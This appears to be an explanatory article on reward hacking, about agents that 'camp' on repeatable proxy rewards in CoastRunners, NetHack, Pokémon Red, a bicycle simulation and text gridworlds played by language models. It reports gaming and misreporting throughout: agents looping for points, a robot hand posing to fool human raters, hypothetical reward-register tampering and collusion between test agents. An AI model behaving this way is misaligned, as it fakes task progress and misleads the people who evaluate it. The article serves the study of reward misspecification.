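# Camping on a Proxy Reward Instead of Doing the Task, With One Agent and With Several

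## What it means to camp on a proxy

The best-known case of camping comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. The program steered its boat in circles around a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

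Camping in this sense has three conditions:

- The behaviour keeps to a small set of states or, where several agents act together, to a small set of joint configurations (who is where, doing what).
- It goes on earning proxy reward there, the proxy being whatever the designers measure in place of what they want.
- The intended task stays undone.

The boat meets all of these conditions. It would not be camping if it were just playing badly, drifting in the lagoon and scoring nothing, or if it played well by circling for a minute, collecting the points and then winning the race.

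"Small" is relative to the task. Winning the dungeon game NetHack involves around fifty dungeon levels, according to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), a report on a competition between NetHack-playing programs. An agent that never leaves the top level or two still walks over many squares and fights many kinds of monsters, but it has stayed in a small part of the game.

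### Terms from reinforcement learning and game theory

Most of the known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns from a numerical *reward* which actions to repeat. At each step the agent observes the current state, acts, and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. An *episode* is one complete run, from the starting position to a death, a finish line or a time limit.

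Training pushes up the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Even a γ close to 1 can make distant rewards count for almost nothing. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. They set γ to 0.99 and let each agent act 15 times a second. A reward 100 steps away, which is less than seven seconds, then counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of its full value. A five-minute game lasts 4,500 steps, so at the first step a reward for winning at the end counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value.

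Jaderberg and colleagues tried rewarding agents for the result alone, and those agents learned nothing, which they attribute to how rare and delayed that reward is. The usual solution is a *shaping reward*, which DeepMind (2020) describes as giving some reward on the way to solving a task instead of only for the final outcome. Quake III's own points scheme does this by giving a player 1 point for picking up the enemy flag and 6 for bringing it home.

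Points of this kind are a *proxy* for winning, and a proxy can rank behaviour wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a precise test. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Their example is a household robot. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and cares about each equally, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. The worse policy gets the higher proxy score, which is reward hacking. But it isn't camping if the attic gives reward only once, because the robot then has no reason to stay there. Camping requires *repeatable reward*, meaning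 reward whose source comes back, like the boat's targets.

Skalse and colleagues also write a policy's value J as the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. F depends only on the policy and the environment, so scoring the same policy with the proxy instead of the true reward changes R but not F. When a policy camps, most of its visits are to a handful of states with high proxy reward and little or no true reward.

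A plain count of steps is better than F for finding camps, because discounting gives late steps little weight. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to reach its camp and spends the other 4,200 steps of the game there. It is in camp for 93 percent of the game, but with γ at 0.99 those steps make up only about 5 percent of its discounted visits.

A *shared reward* is one signal that every member of a team receives, such as a win or a loss. The reward in Quake III is only partly shared, since a player gets 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate captures it. A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Suppose two agents have to lift a crate together and both are standing by the wall. Neither gains by walking to the crate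 while the other stays put, so standing by the wall is an equilibrium, though a poor one. Unlike a local optimum, which only rules out improvement from small changes, an equilibrium rules out gains from a change of any size by a single agent.

### Tampering, one-off exploits and preparation

An agent can also get undeserved reward through *reward tampering*, which Skalse and colleagues describe as corrupting the process that generates the reward signal, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory register that stores the reward. The boat hit real targets and the game counted them correctly, so the boat did not tamper with its reward.

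Some researchers draw a firm line between tampering with a reward and gaming one that works as built, but Skalse and colleagues call the line "somewhat imprecise". If the state description includes the sensor, a reward function could in principle forbid touching it, and tampering becomes another bad action that the designers forgot to penalise. An agent can also tamper and camp at the same time, for example by setting its own score register to the maximum and staying beside it for the rest of the episode.

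*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, includes a less clear-cut example. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video clips whether a simulated robot hand was getting better at grasping an object. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. If the hand holds that pose and keeps winning approval, it meets every condition for camping, but it wins that approval by misleading the judges about what they are seeing. The original team fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth. This changed what the judges could see but not what they were asked to reward, which makes the case look closer to tampering than the boat example.

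A one-off exploit gives the agent a single reward, so there is no stream of reward to stay for. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from NetHack in which the agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent reached a 40 percent success rate, which was unheard of, by staying on the first level and finding and eating a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make each monster's appearance change at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. This closely resembles camping, because the agent stays in a small area and leaves the task undone. But the reward comes from one false success, so a cap on repeat rewards would not prevent it. A program that ends its own episode resembles camping even less. Some NetHack competitors had their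 programs quit once the score passed a set value, which Hambro and colleagues attribute to saving time.

Preparation is harder to distinguish from camping because the two can look identical for a while. Getting a diamond in the building game Minecraft takes a person around ten minutes of continuous play, and the player spends the early part gathering wood and making tools. A recording of the first two minutes would show a player who has hardly left the trees and has no diamond. If there is a shaping reward for logs, the player has been collecting that too. Telling the two apart requires watching longer to see whether the player ever uses the wood to make anything.

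Sometimes earning a proxy reward doesn't bring an agent closer to completing the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that found a glitch in the Minecraft recipe book. By clicking on an item and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make the item appear without crafting it. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item, but the agent could not use a crafting table obtained this way to make a pickaxe. The score alone could not distinguish the glitch from real preparation, but the difference showed in what the agent could do next.

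### Waiting in the enemy base

Staying put can also be good play. In capture the flag, a player scores by touching the flag in the opposing team's base and carrying it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents in two-against-two games. To find patterns in how the agents played, they cut the games into two-second clips, described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts about things like which room the agent was in and who had the flag, and used an algorithm to sort the clips into 32 clusters. They called one cluster "opponent base camping", which means waiting in the other team's base for the flag to reappear.

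This waiting isn't camping on a proxy by the conditions above. The agents' rewards came from 13 kinds of game event, and standing in a base is not one of them, so waiting there earns no reward. The reward comes when the flag returns and the agent grabs it. More importantly, these agents did the task. In the evaluation games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

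Jaderberg and colleagues did not measure how much base camping adds to an agent's chance of winning, though their paper is sometimes cited as if it had shown that the tactic helps. They call it a well-known human tactic, and they saw it only in the full version of their agent, which processes the game on a fast and a slow timescale. The full version was also the strongest, which suggests that camping may help, but it differed from the weaker versions in many other ways. The case for the tactic rests mostly on the rules of the game, since a player who is already in the base when the flag comes back doesn't have to travel there.

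Base camping appeared early in training, when the agents' internal reward put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. That weight later fell, because an outer loop kept adjusting the internal rewards towards whatever won games. Jaderberg and colleagues do not claim that the weight caused the camping. An agent that waited in the enemy base, collected a point for each pick-up and never carried a flag home would be camping on a proxy in the full sense, though a two-second clip of it waiting would look the same as a clip of the base camping they observed.

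### The word, and who does the optimising

The word "camping" comes from video games, where it means sitting in one good spot and waiting for opponents or items to come. Players usually use it as a complaint. Quake III Arena, from 1999, has computer-controlled opponents with adjustable personality settings, including CAMPER, JUMPER and CROUCHER. In the bots that Jaderberg and colleagues used for comparison, the CAMPER setting is zero at the lowest skill level, rises to 0.5 in the middle levels, and returns to zero at the highest.

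Dharna and colleagues apply the word to reward hacking. They write that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack competition learned to "camp" in the early dungeon levels and kill monsters there for points. Some of these agents may not have learned to do this, because much of the winning code was hand-written. Hambro and colleagues, who ran the competition, describe "the intentional restriction of the agent to the top-level dungeons" and say that many teams chose strategies that raised the score at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. The definition of camping doesn't require a learning algorithm. In the hand-written cases, people did the optimising by submitting a program, looking at the score and changing the program. The competition as a whole received 631 submissions over 144 days.

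An evolutionary search, which varies a set of designs at random and keeps the ones that score best, can also camp on a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used such a search to look for a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The scoring rule gave credit for any output, even noise, and checked for stability over only two milliseconds. The search settled on a circuit that got a near-perfect score by working as a radio receiver, amplifying stray signals from nearby computers. The small region in this case is a region of possible circuit designs, which stretches the word a little, but the search stayed where the score was high without producing an oscillator.

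### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about why agents camp. DeepMind says that rewarding the boat for hitting targets changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles earned the most reward. On that account, the agent learned correctly from a reward that the designers had specified wrongly. Skalse and colleagues point out that not all known examples of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy, since reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are worse than the best available. An agent might therefore camp even though finishing the task would have earned more proxy reward, because it never learned to finish. Better exploration could help such an agent finish the task, but where camping is optimal under the proxy, it would only help the agent start camping sooner.

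The other dispute is whether camping on a proxy is different when there are several agents. Dharna and colleagues offer support for both answers. They liken the boat to a team of StarCraft II agents that farmed an enemy's regenerating shields, with a similar flaw in the reward and a similar result. But they describe collusion between agents that were supposed to test one another as "a new vulnerability". A single agent like the boat has no one to collude with, and it can stop camping without needing a partner to stop too.

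## Single-agent cases: CoastRunners, NetHack and Pokémon Red

Both disputes depend on the details of particular cases, and some of those details have changed as people retold them. The earliest case here involves a bicycle and came eighteen years before the CoastRunners boat.

### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, successfully taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Researchers often cite the paper for a failure along the way. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) reports that the agent learned to circle the goal and collect reward repeatedly.

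In the usual account, the proxy was a shaping reward that gave the agent points for getting closer to the goal and deducted none for moving away. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each metre closer and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 60 metres across earns 60 points per lap, because half of each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and the other half loses no points. After 17 laps the agent has 1,020 points and is back where it started, and it can keep circling for more points until the episode ends.

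The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the claim that the bicycle circled the goal. A bicycle riding in a circle centred exactly on the goal stays at a constant distance from it and earns no reward. To earn any, it would have to ride in an off-centre circle or circle somewhere else, and some accounts say it circled the starting point.

An equal penalty for moving away removes the gain, since the two halves of each lap then cancel out. Mirchandani and colleagues use a different fix. Their agents follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a key, and get a bonus for useful steps like going to the ball. An agent can earn each bonus at most once per episode, a limit meant to prevent cycles like the bicycle's.

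### CoastRunners

OpenAI trained the CoastRunners boat using Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents. Dharna and colleagues instead call CoastRunners an Atari game and group it with the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for testing agents. OpenAI's post is more reliable on this point because it is the first-hand account.

The intended task in CoastRunners was to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The proxy was the game's score, which a player earns by hitting targets along the route. Progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

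The agent timed its laps of the lagoon to reach the targets just as they reappeared, and it kept doing this despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. OpenAI says that the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players, and that circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. The second claim is stronger, because human players might have been poor at collecting targets, but OpenAI gives no figure for it. Neither claim shows that circling was the best policy available.

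The loop depended on the targets coming back and on three of them being close enough together for a boat to hit them all on one short lap. If they had not come back, the agent could have scored only three hits in the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the track had no lagoon. That seems right, though it is an untested guess. They conclude that designers have to judge a reward function together with the environment. The same points scheme might have been a good proxy for racing on a track where each target could be hit only once.

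OpenAI does not report a repaired boat. Its post suggests some research directions that might have helped:

- The agent could imitate people playing the game, since nearly all of them would try to finish the course.
- People could rate the agent's episodes or share control with it. OpenAI thinks a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough.
- The agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, which would probably put finishing first.

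OpenAI also warns that the last of these could go wrong. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes are much higher. A more direct fix would be to reward each target only once, or to reward progress around the track.

### The NetHack Challenge

The intended task in the 2021 NetHack Challenge was to win the game, which players call *ascending*. The character has to go down through the dungeon, retrieve an amulet and get back out. The organisers knew that the in-game score was only a proxy for this, and they ranked entries first by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. In the final phase each submission played 4,096 games. None of them won a game, so they all tied at zero ascensions and the median score decided the competition.

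The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's score. An ascending game scores at least 12,200. Ascending games by human players averaged 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000, about 1,300 times the winning entry's median. In CoastRunners, the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, whereas a NetHack program that could win would normally score vastly more by winning than by staying near the surface.

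The score still tracks progress only loosely. About one in 20 of the winning program's games as a Valkyrie, one of the strongest starting characters, scored over 30,000, more than twice the minimum for an ascending game. A similar share reached level 10 of a dungeon with around 50 levels, but usually not in the high-scoring games. Some expert human players try to ascend with as low a score as possible.

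Ranking by the median also rewarded caution. The organisers made each program play every type of starting character, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer. The median is unaffected by how high the best scores are, so a program that doubled its best Valkyrie scores would have gained nothing. Keeping a Tourist alive for longer, however, could lift a game from the lower half to the upper half. Hambro and colleagues say this gave teams a strong incentive to concentrate on their weaker characters. Staying on the top levels protects those characters from dangerous monsters.

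The reward was repeatable because killing monsters earns points and NetHack keeps adding new ones to a level while the player is there. But Hambro and colleagues think that staying near the surface probably contributed to the many deaths involving starvation, since an agent that does not explore soon runs out of food. Even for the winning entry, 32 percent of games ended while the character had fainted from hunger. Camping in NetHack therefore tends to end by itself, unlike the boat's camping in CoastRunners.

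### Who decided to stay on the first level?

Dharna and colleagues' statement that the agents learned to camp is too simple for at least one of the leading entries.

Hambro and colleagues plotted how often each finalist reached each dungeon level. They say the results suggest that two entries, Neural 1 and Neural 3, were restricted to the first level. Characters in these entries could still end up deeper by accidentally teleporting or falling through a hole.

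The labels seem to follow the final rankings, which would make Neural 1 an entry called RAPH. Its team wrote the routines for exploring, eating and managing items by hand, and trained a neural network only for fighting, which they say accounts for most of the score. The network took control when a monster was near. It trained on stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, and everything else was fast-forwarded. It had little chance to learn when to take the stairs, so the restriction almost certainly came from the code the team wrote by hand.

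Neural 3 appears to be Chaotic-Dwarven-GPT-5, which is unrelated to OpenAI's later model. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, describe it as the best entry that learned entirely from data. Its restriction may be camping that the agent learned, but a team can get the same effect by removing the command for going downstairs.

Even learned behaviour often involved a lot of human tuning. Team KakaoBrain, which came second among the neural entries, trained separate agents for five of the starting characters and gave most of them extra reward for killing monsters in a way that suited the character. The Ranger got a bonus for kills by firing and the Tourist for kills by throwing. The team said it aimed to improve the score.

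### AutoAscend: camping or preparing?

AutoAscend, the overall winner, is harder to classify. Its team wrote the whole program by hand. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes its general strategy as staying on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descending quickly. Experience level measures a character's strength and rises as the character kills monsters.

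During the first phase, AutoAscend looks like a camper because it stays in a small area and earns points while getting no closer to the amulet. It then leaves, giving up fairly safe points for levels where the character is much more likely to die. It also puts effort into things that help later. It can dip a long sword into a fountain to get the powerful sword Excalibur, and in its most advanced games it solves a set of puzzle levels to gain more experience. This makes it more like the Minecraft player who gathers wood and then builds tools with it.

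It is still unclear whether all of the waiting is preparation, because the team was competing on median score. Experience level 8 may have given the best score, while a different threshold might have taken the character deeper. Running the program with several thresholds would help to settle this. The waiting is good preparation if score and depth peak at the same threshold, but some of it is camping if score peaks at a higher threshold than depth.

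A single game may not show whether a program would ever leave, either. If the character dies at experience level 6, the game contains only the first phase and looks the same as one played by a program that never leaves. Telling the two programs apart takes many games or a look at the code. Piterbarg and colleagues ran AutoAscend for about 110,000 games and got a median score of 5,147 and a mean of 8,166. The mean is so far above the median because a minority of games scored much higher than the typical one, but these figures don't show how much of the extra score came from going deeper.

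### How researchers measure NetHack now

After the competition, Hambro and colleagues called for a measure that better reflects progress in the game. They suggested giving credit for achievements along the way, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does. BALROG, a 2025 benchmark that tests language models on games, introduced a measure called *progression*. It uses records of human games to convert the character's deepest dungeon level and highest experience level into a percentage estimate of progress.

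*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports score, progression and deepest dungeon level side by side, because the score "is not always aligned with winning". It compares language models that play with single game commands and models that choose from 78 ready-made routines, or *skills*, for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting. For models with no training on the game, the three measures broadly agree. On average across 14 models, skills raised the score from 84 to 318, progression from 0.69 to 1.98 percent, and the deepest level from 1.19 to 2.88.

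They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, using the change in game score as the reward. The table gives the averages before and after training.

| Model and controls | Score | Progression (%) | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single commands | 22.0 → 203.1 | 0.12 → 1.54 | 1.08 → 1.46 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, single commands | 36.3 → 334.9 | 0.29 → 1.94 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
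| Llama-3.1-8B, skills | 178.4 → 549.5 | 1.59 → 3.45 | 2.48 → 4.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills | 215.9 → 674.5 | 1.49 → 4.36 | 2.45 → 5.51 |

With single commands, training multiplied both models' scores by about nine, but on average they still got no deeper than the first or second level. With skills, the scores only tripled, but the models went two or three levels deeper than before.

Trained Qwen with single commands scores higher than untrained Qwen with skills, 335 against 216, but it gets almost a full level less deep. Its progression is also higher, 1.94 percent against 1.49, because progression counts experience levels, which a character can gain by killing monsters on the first level. Progression is therefore a better measure than the raw score, but it can still reward camping, which shows most clearly in the deepest level reached.

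Cupiał and colleagues do not say that the models with single commands were camping, and these averages cannot prove that they were. A model that has to choose every step separately may just be bad at finding the stairs. Either way, most of these models had hardly left the first level, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that they had got far better at NetHack.

### Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red the player travels between towns, collects and trains creatures, and defeats the leaders of eight gyms. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader, so a reward for that alone gives it very little to learn from. The programmer Peter Whidden, who presented his project in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), first rewarded his agent for seeing new things.

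Dharna and colleagues print his account of how the reward worked. At each step, the program compared the current screen with a store of shrunken images of earlier screens. If none was similar enough, the agent got a reward and the program added the new screen to the store. The proxy was the number of screens that looked new, and the intended task was to explore the game and make progress in it.

At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. But once outdoors, it stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, which kept combining to produce screens that the program counted as new. According to Whidden, the agent earned more reward by watching this scenery than by setting off for the next town.

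Suppose the water has four animation frames, the flowers have four, and each of two people can stand on any of 20 squares. If these all vary independently, an agent standing still can see 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 different screens. Each screen earns a reward only once, but there are enough of them to keep an agent collecting rewards for a long time, and it can find more new screens by stepping to the side.

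Whidden fixed this by raising the novelty threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. Because a moving flower changes only a few pixels while a new route changes most of the screen, the agent then began to explore the rest of the map. This was an easy fix, as Whidden says, but if the threshold were too high, the agent would get no reward for reaching a new place that looked like an old one.

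Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that seeks out the unexpected and gets stuck watching static on a television. Dharna and colleagues say the trap depended on a reward for novelty, random animations, and an agent that sees raw pixels. They suggest that an agent that perceived only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape or colour, would have avoided the trap, but might just have found other ways to trigger novelty. But the novelty check itself would have to change, because Whidden's program computed the reward from screen images and would have kept rewarding new arrangements of water and flowers whatever the agent could see.

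The agent got away from the flowers but still did not finish the game. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that after 50,000 hours of training, the agent could beat the first gym leader but could not find its way through Mt. Moon, the cave before the second gym. Whidden later worked with other researchers on *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), whose agent gets as far as completing Cerulean City, the home of the second gym. When the researchers varied the training set-up, they still found agents exploiting particular reward signals.

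### Where the repeatable reward comes from

The reward repeats for different reasons in these cases. In CoastRunners, the game puts back the same three targets. The bicycle agent makes its reward available again by riding away from the goal. In NetHack and Pokémon Red, the game keeps producing new monsters and new screens for the agent to collect reward from. These differences affect which fixes can work. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the boat from earning more reward by circling the lagoon. The same fix wouldn't help in Pokémon Red, where Whidden's novelty reward already counted each screen only once, or in NetHack, where a character can kill each monster only once.

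| Case | Intended task | Proxy | Source of repeatable reward | What ends the supply | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (1998) | Ride to a goal | Getting closer to the goal, on the usual account | Moving away costs nothing, so the agent can gain the same metres again | The end of the episode | Charge for moving away, or pay each bonus once |
| CoastRunners (2016) | Finish the race | Points for hitting targets | Three targets in a lagoon reappear | The end of the episode | OpenAI suggests demonstrations, human feedback and learning from similar games, but reports no test on the boat |
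| NetHack Challenge (2021) | Win the game | Median in-game score, once every entry had tied on wins | New monsters keep arriving on the upper levels | Hunger or another cause of death | Later researchers report progression and dungeon level beside the score |
| Pokémon Red (2023) | Explore and progress through the game | Number of screens that look new | Animations and moving people keep producing new screens | The store eventually holds every combination | Whidden raised the novelty threshold |

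## Two explanations: a wrong reward or a learner that got stuck

A source of repeatable reward makes camping possible, but an agent stays there for one of two reasons. Either the designers wrote the wrong reward, so that camping is the best policy under the proxy, or the learner got stuck before finding a better policy.

We should expect a better learner to camp more reliably if the reward is wrong, and to stop camping if the original learner was stuck.

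### When a loop beats the finish

Suppose an agent can either go round a loop that pays r every k steps, or head for a finish that is d steps away and pays G once. Discounting multiplies the loop's first payment by γᵏ, its second by γ²ᵏ, and so on, so looping forever is worth

rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ).

Finishing is worth Gγᵈ. Looping is therefore the better choice whenever

G < rγᵏ / (γᵈ(1 − γᵏ)).

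This assumes that finishing ends the episode, that the agent earns no points on the way to the finish, and that the loop never stops giving points. The table shows the results for a loop that gives 1 point every 10 steps and a finish 50 steps away.

| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Share of the finishing reward that survives 50 steps | Finishing reward needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
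| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.5% | 104 |
| 0.978 | 4.0 | 33% | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 61% | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 95% | 105 |

A short-sighted agent prefers the loop because the finish is too far away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the finishing reward loses almost all its value, while the loop's first reward, only 10 steps away, keeps 35 percent. With a discount factor of 0.999, the finishing reward keeps nearly all its value, but the agent can still prefer the loop because it never ends. The rewards from dozens of future laps also keep nearly all their value, and the finishing reward has to exceed their total.

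Finishing compares best with lapping at an intermediate discount factor, where γᵏ equals 1 − k/d. In this example, that discount factor is about 0.978, and the finish reward must still be 12 times the lap reward for the agent to prefer finishing. Making an agent more far-sighted is therefore an unreliable way to stop camping. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 helps here, but raising it further to 0.999 undoes the benefit.

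The agent can't do better by looping for a while and finishing later, because the value of that plan always lies between the value of looping forever and the value of finishing at once. A time limit changes this. Suppose the episode lasts 1,000 steps without discounting. An agent that loops throughout earns 100 points, while one that loops for 950 steps and then finishes earns 95 plus G. Any finishing reward above 5 now makes the second plan better, provided the agent can tell how much time is left.

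Rewards collected along the way also add to the score for finishing. In CoastRunners these come from targets on the route, but according to OpenAI, circling still scored more. The boat's behaviour therefore fits the wrong-reward explanation, at least for the choice between circling and racing.

### Almost every proxy can rank some policies wrongly

The inequality covers one simple layout. Skalse and colleagues ask more generally when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions *unhackable* on a set of policies if the functions never rank two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. One function may still rank two policies equally when the other ranks one of them higher.

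Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if one of them is *trivial* there, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if they are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in the set identically. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy along with every small change to that policy's action probabilities.

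The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, contains an open set. So if the true reward isn't trivial, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it is trivial or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as there are at least two actions and the agent can reach every state.

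The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts. Each reward therefore acts like a tilted board with one steepest uphill direction. If two boards tilt in different directions, some step always goes up on one and down on the other. No such step exists if one board is flat (a trivial reward) or if both tilt the same way (equivalent rewards). An open set of policies leaves room to take the step.

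The theorem still applies if bad policies are excluded and the set contains only those whose value is within some small margin of the best. It doesn't apply to finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to the original. In their cleaning example, rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe even though the owner also wants the kitchen clean, because cleaning one room never gets more reward than cleaning two.

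The theorem does not show how often camps occur. It guarantees that the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but no learner may ever reach those policies, or their true rewards may barely differ. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases in which a policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem also does not address repeatable reward, which a camp needs.

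### When the learner stops short

In the loop example, suppose the finish pays 1,000 points, which makes finishing worth more than looping at every discount factor in the table. The agent may still never find the finish. If it starts by moving randomly in four directions, and only one sequence of moves completes each route, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the 10-step loop on a given try. Its chance of completing the 50-step route to the finish is less than one in 10³⁰. The odds are better in real environments, but the agent will still normally find the loop first.

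After that, most changes to the agent's behaviour reduce its total reward, which makes the loop a local optimum. If the agent leaves the loop for 20 steps, it misses two rewards and gains nothing unless it goes all the way to the finish.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier work by Marin Toromanoff and colleagues in which agents playing the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist got stuck in sub-optimal loops that kept giving them a small reward. Learners can also stay far below the best score for a long time without anyone noticing. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Many researchers had studied it before an agent in 2021 learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

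NetHack also fits the stuck-learner explanation, because winning scores far more than staying near the surface. With the hand-written entries, the teams themselves got stuck, since none of them could write a program that won.

This depends on what counts as the proxy. The competition ranked programs by undiscounted score, but a learning algorithm usually maximises discounted return. Suppose a win were worth 7 million points, all received 20,000 steps in the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, it would be worth about 0.014 points at the start, less than killing a newt. An agent that stayed on the first level could then be stuck when judged by score and still have the best policy for its discounted return.

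### Language models in a boat race

The clearest recent controlled study of these failures uses an older set of small test environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced these environments, which are grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. Each has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. One of them, Boat Race, is a miniature version of CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to do laps around a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows.

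Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the environments into text so that language models could play them. They first tested four models from 2025, without training them on the task, in episodes of 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention a goal or a reward. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. GRPO has a model play several episodes from the same start and reinforces the ones that did better than the others.

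The table gives average Boat Race scores. The figures after training are approximate, and the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
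| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after training | −24.2 → 22 | −23.1 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before → after training | −35.2 → 22 | −28.7 → 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the results without training as reward hacking, on weak evidence. In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares and continued after noting that it was oscillating. But it had no information about the reward, so it may have been confused. Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost nearly 20 points per episode, which is bad play rather than camping.

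The trained models are a much better example. Models of all four sizes learned to step onto an arrow, step back and step on again, which earned them plenty of observed reward without making any progress.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the behavior to a failure of exploration. They argue that a language model is competent enough to find the nearest reward at once, so it never tries a full lap. The reward scheme suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a lap earns no more than stepping back and forth. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), another study that uses Boat Race, gives the rules as 3 points for entering an arrow square clockwise and −1 for every step. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 points. Stepping onto an arrow and back earns 1 point in two steps, so it also earns 4 points in eight.

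Doing laps and stepping back and forth both earn +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so they are worth the same under any discount factor. No policy can earn more, because no two arrows are next to each other. The maximum in 50 steps is 25 points, and the model that did laps and the models that stepped back and forth all came close to that.

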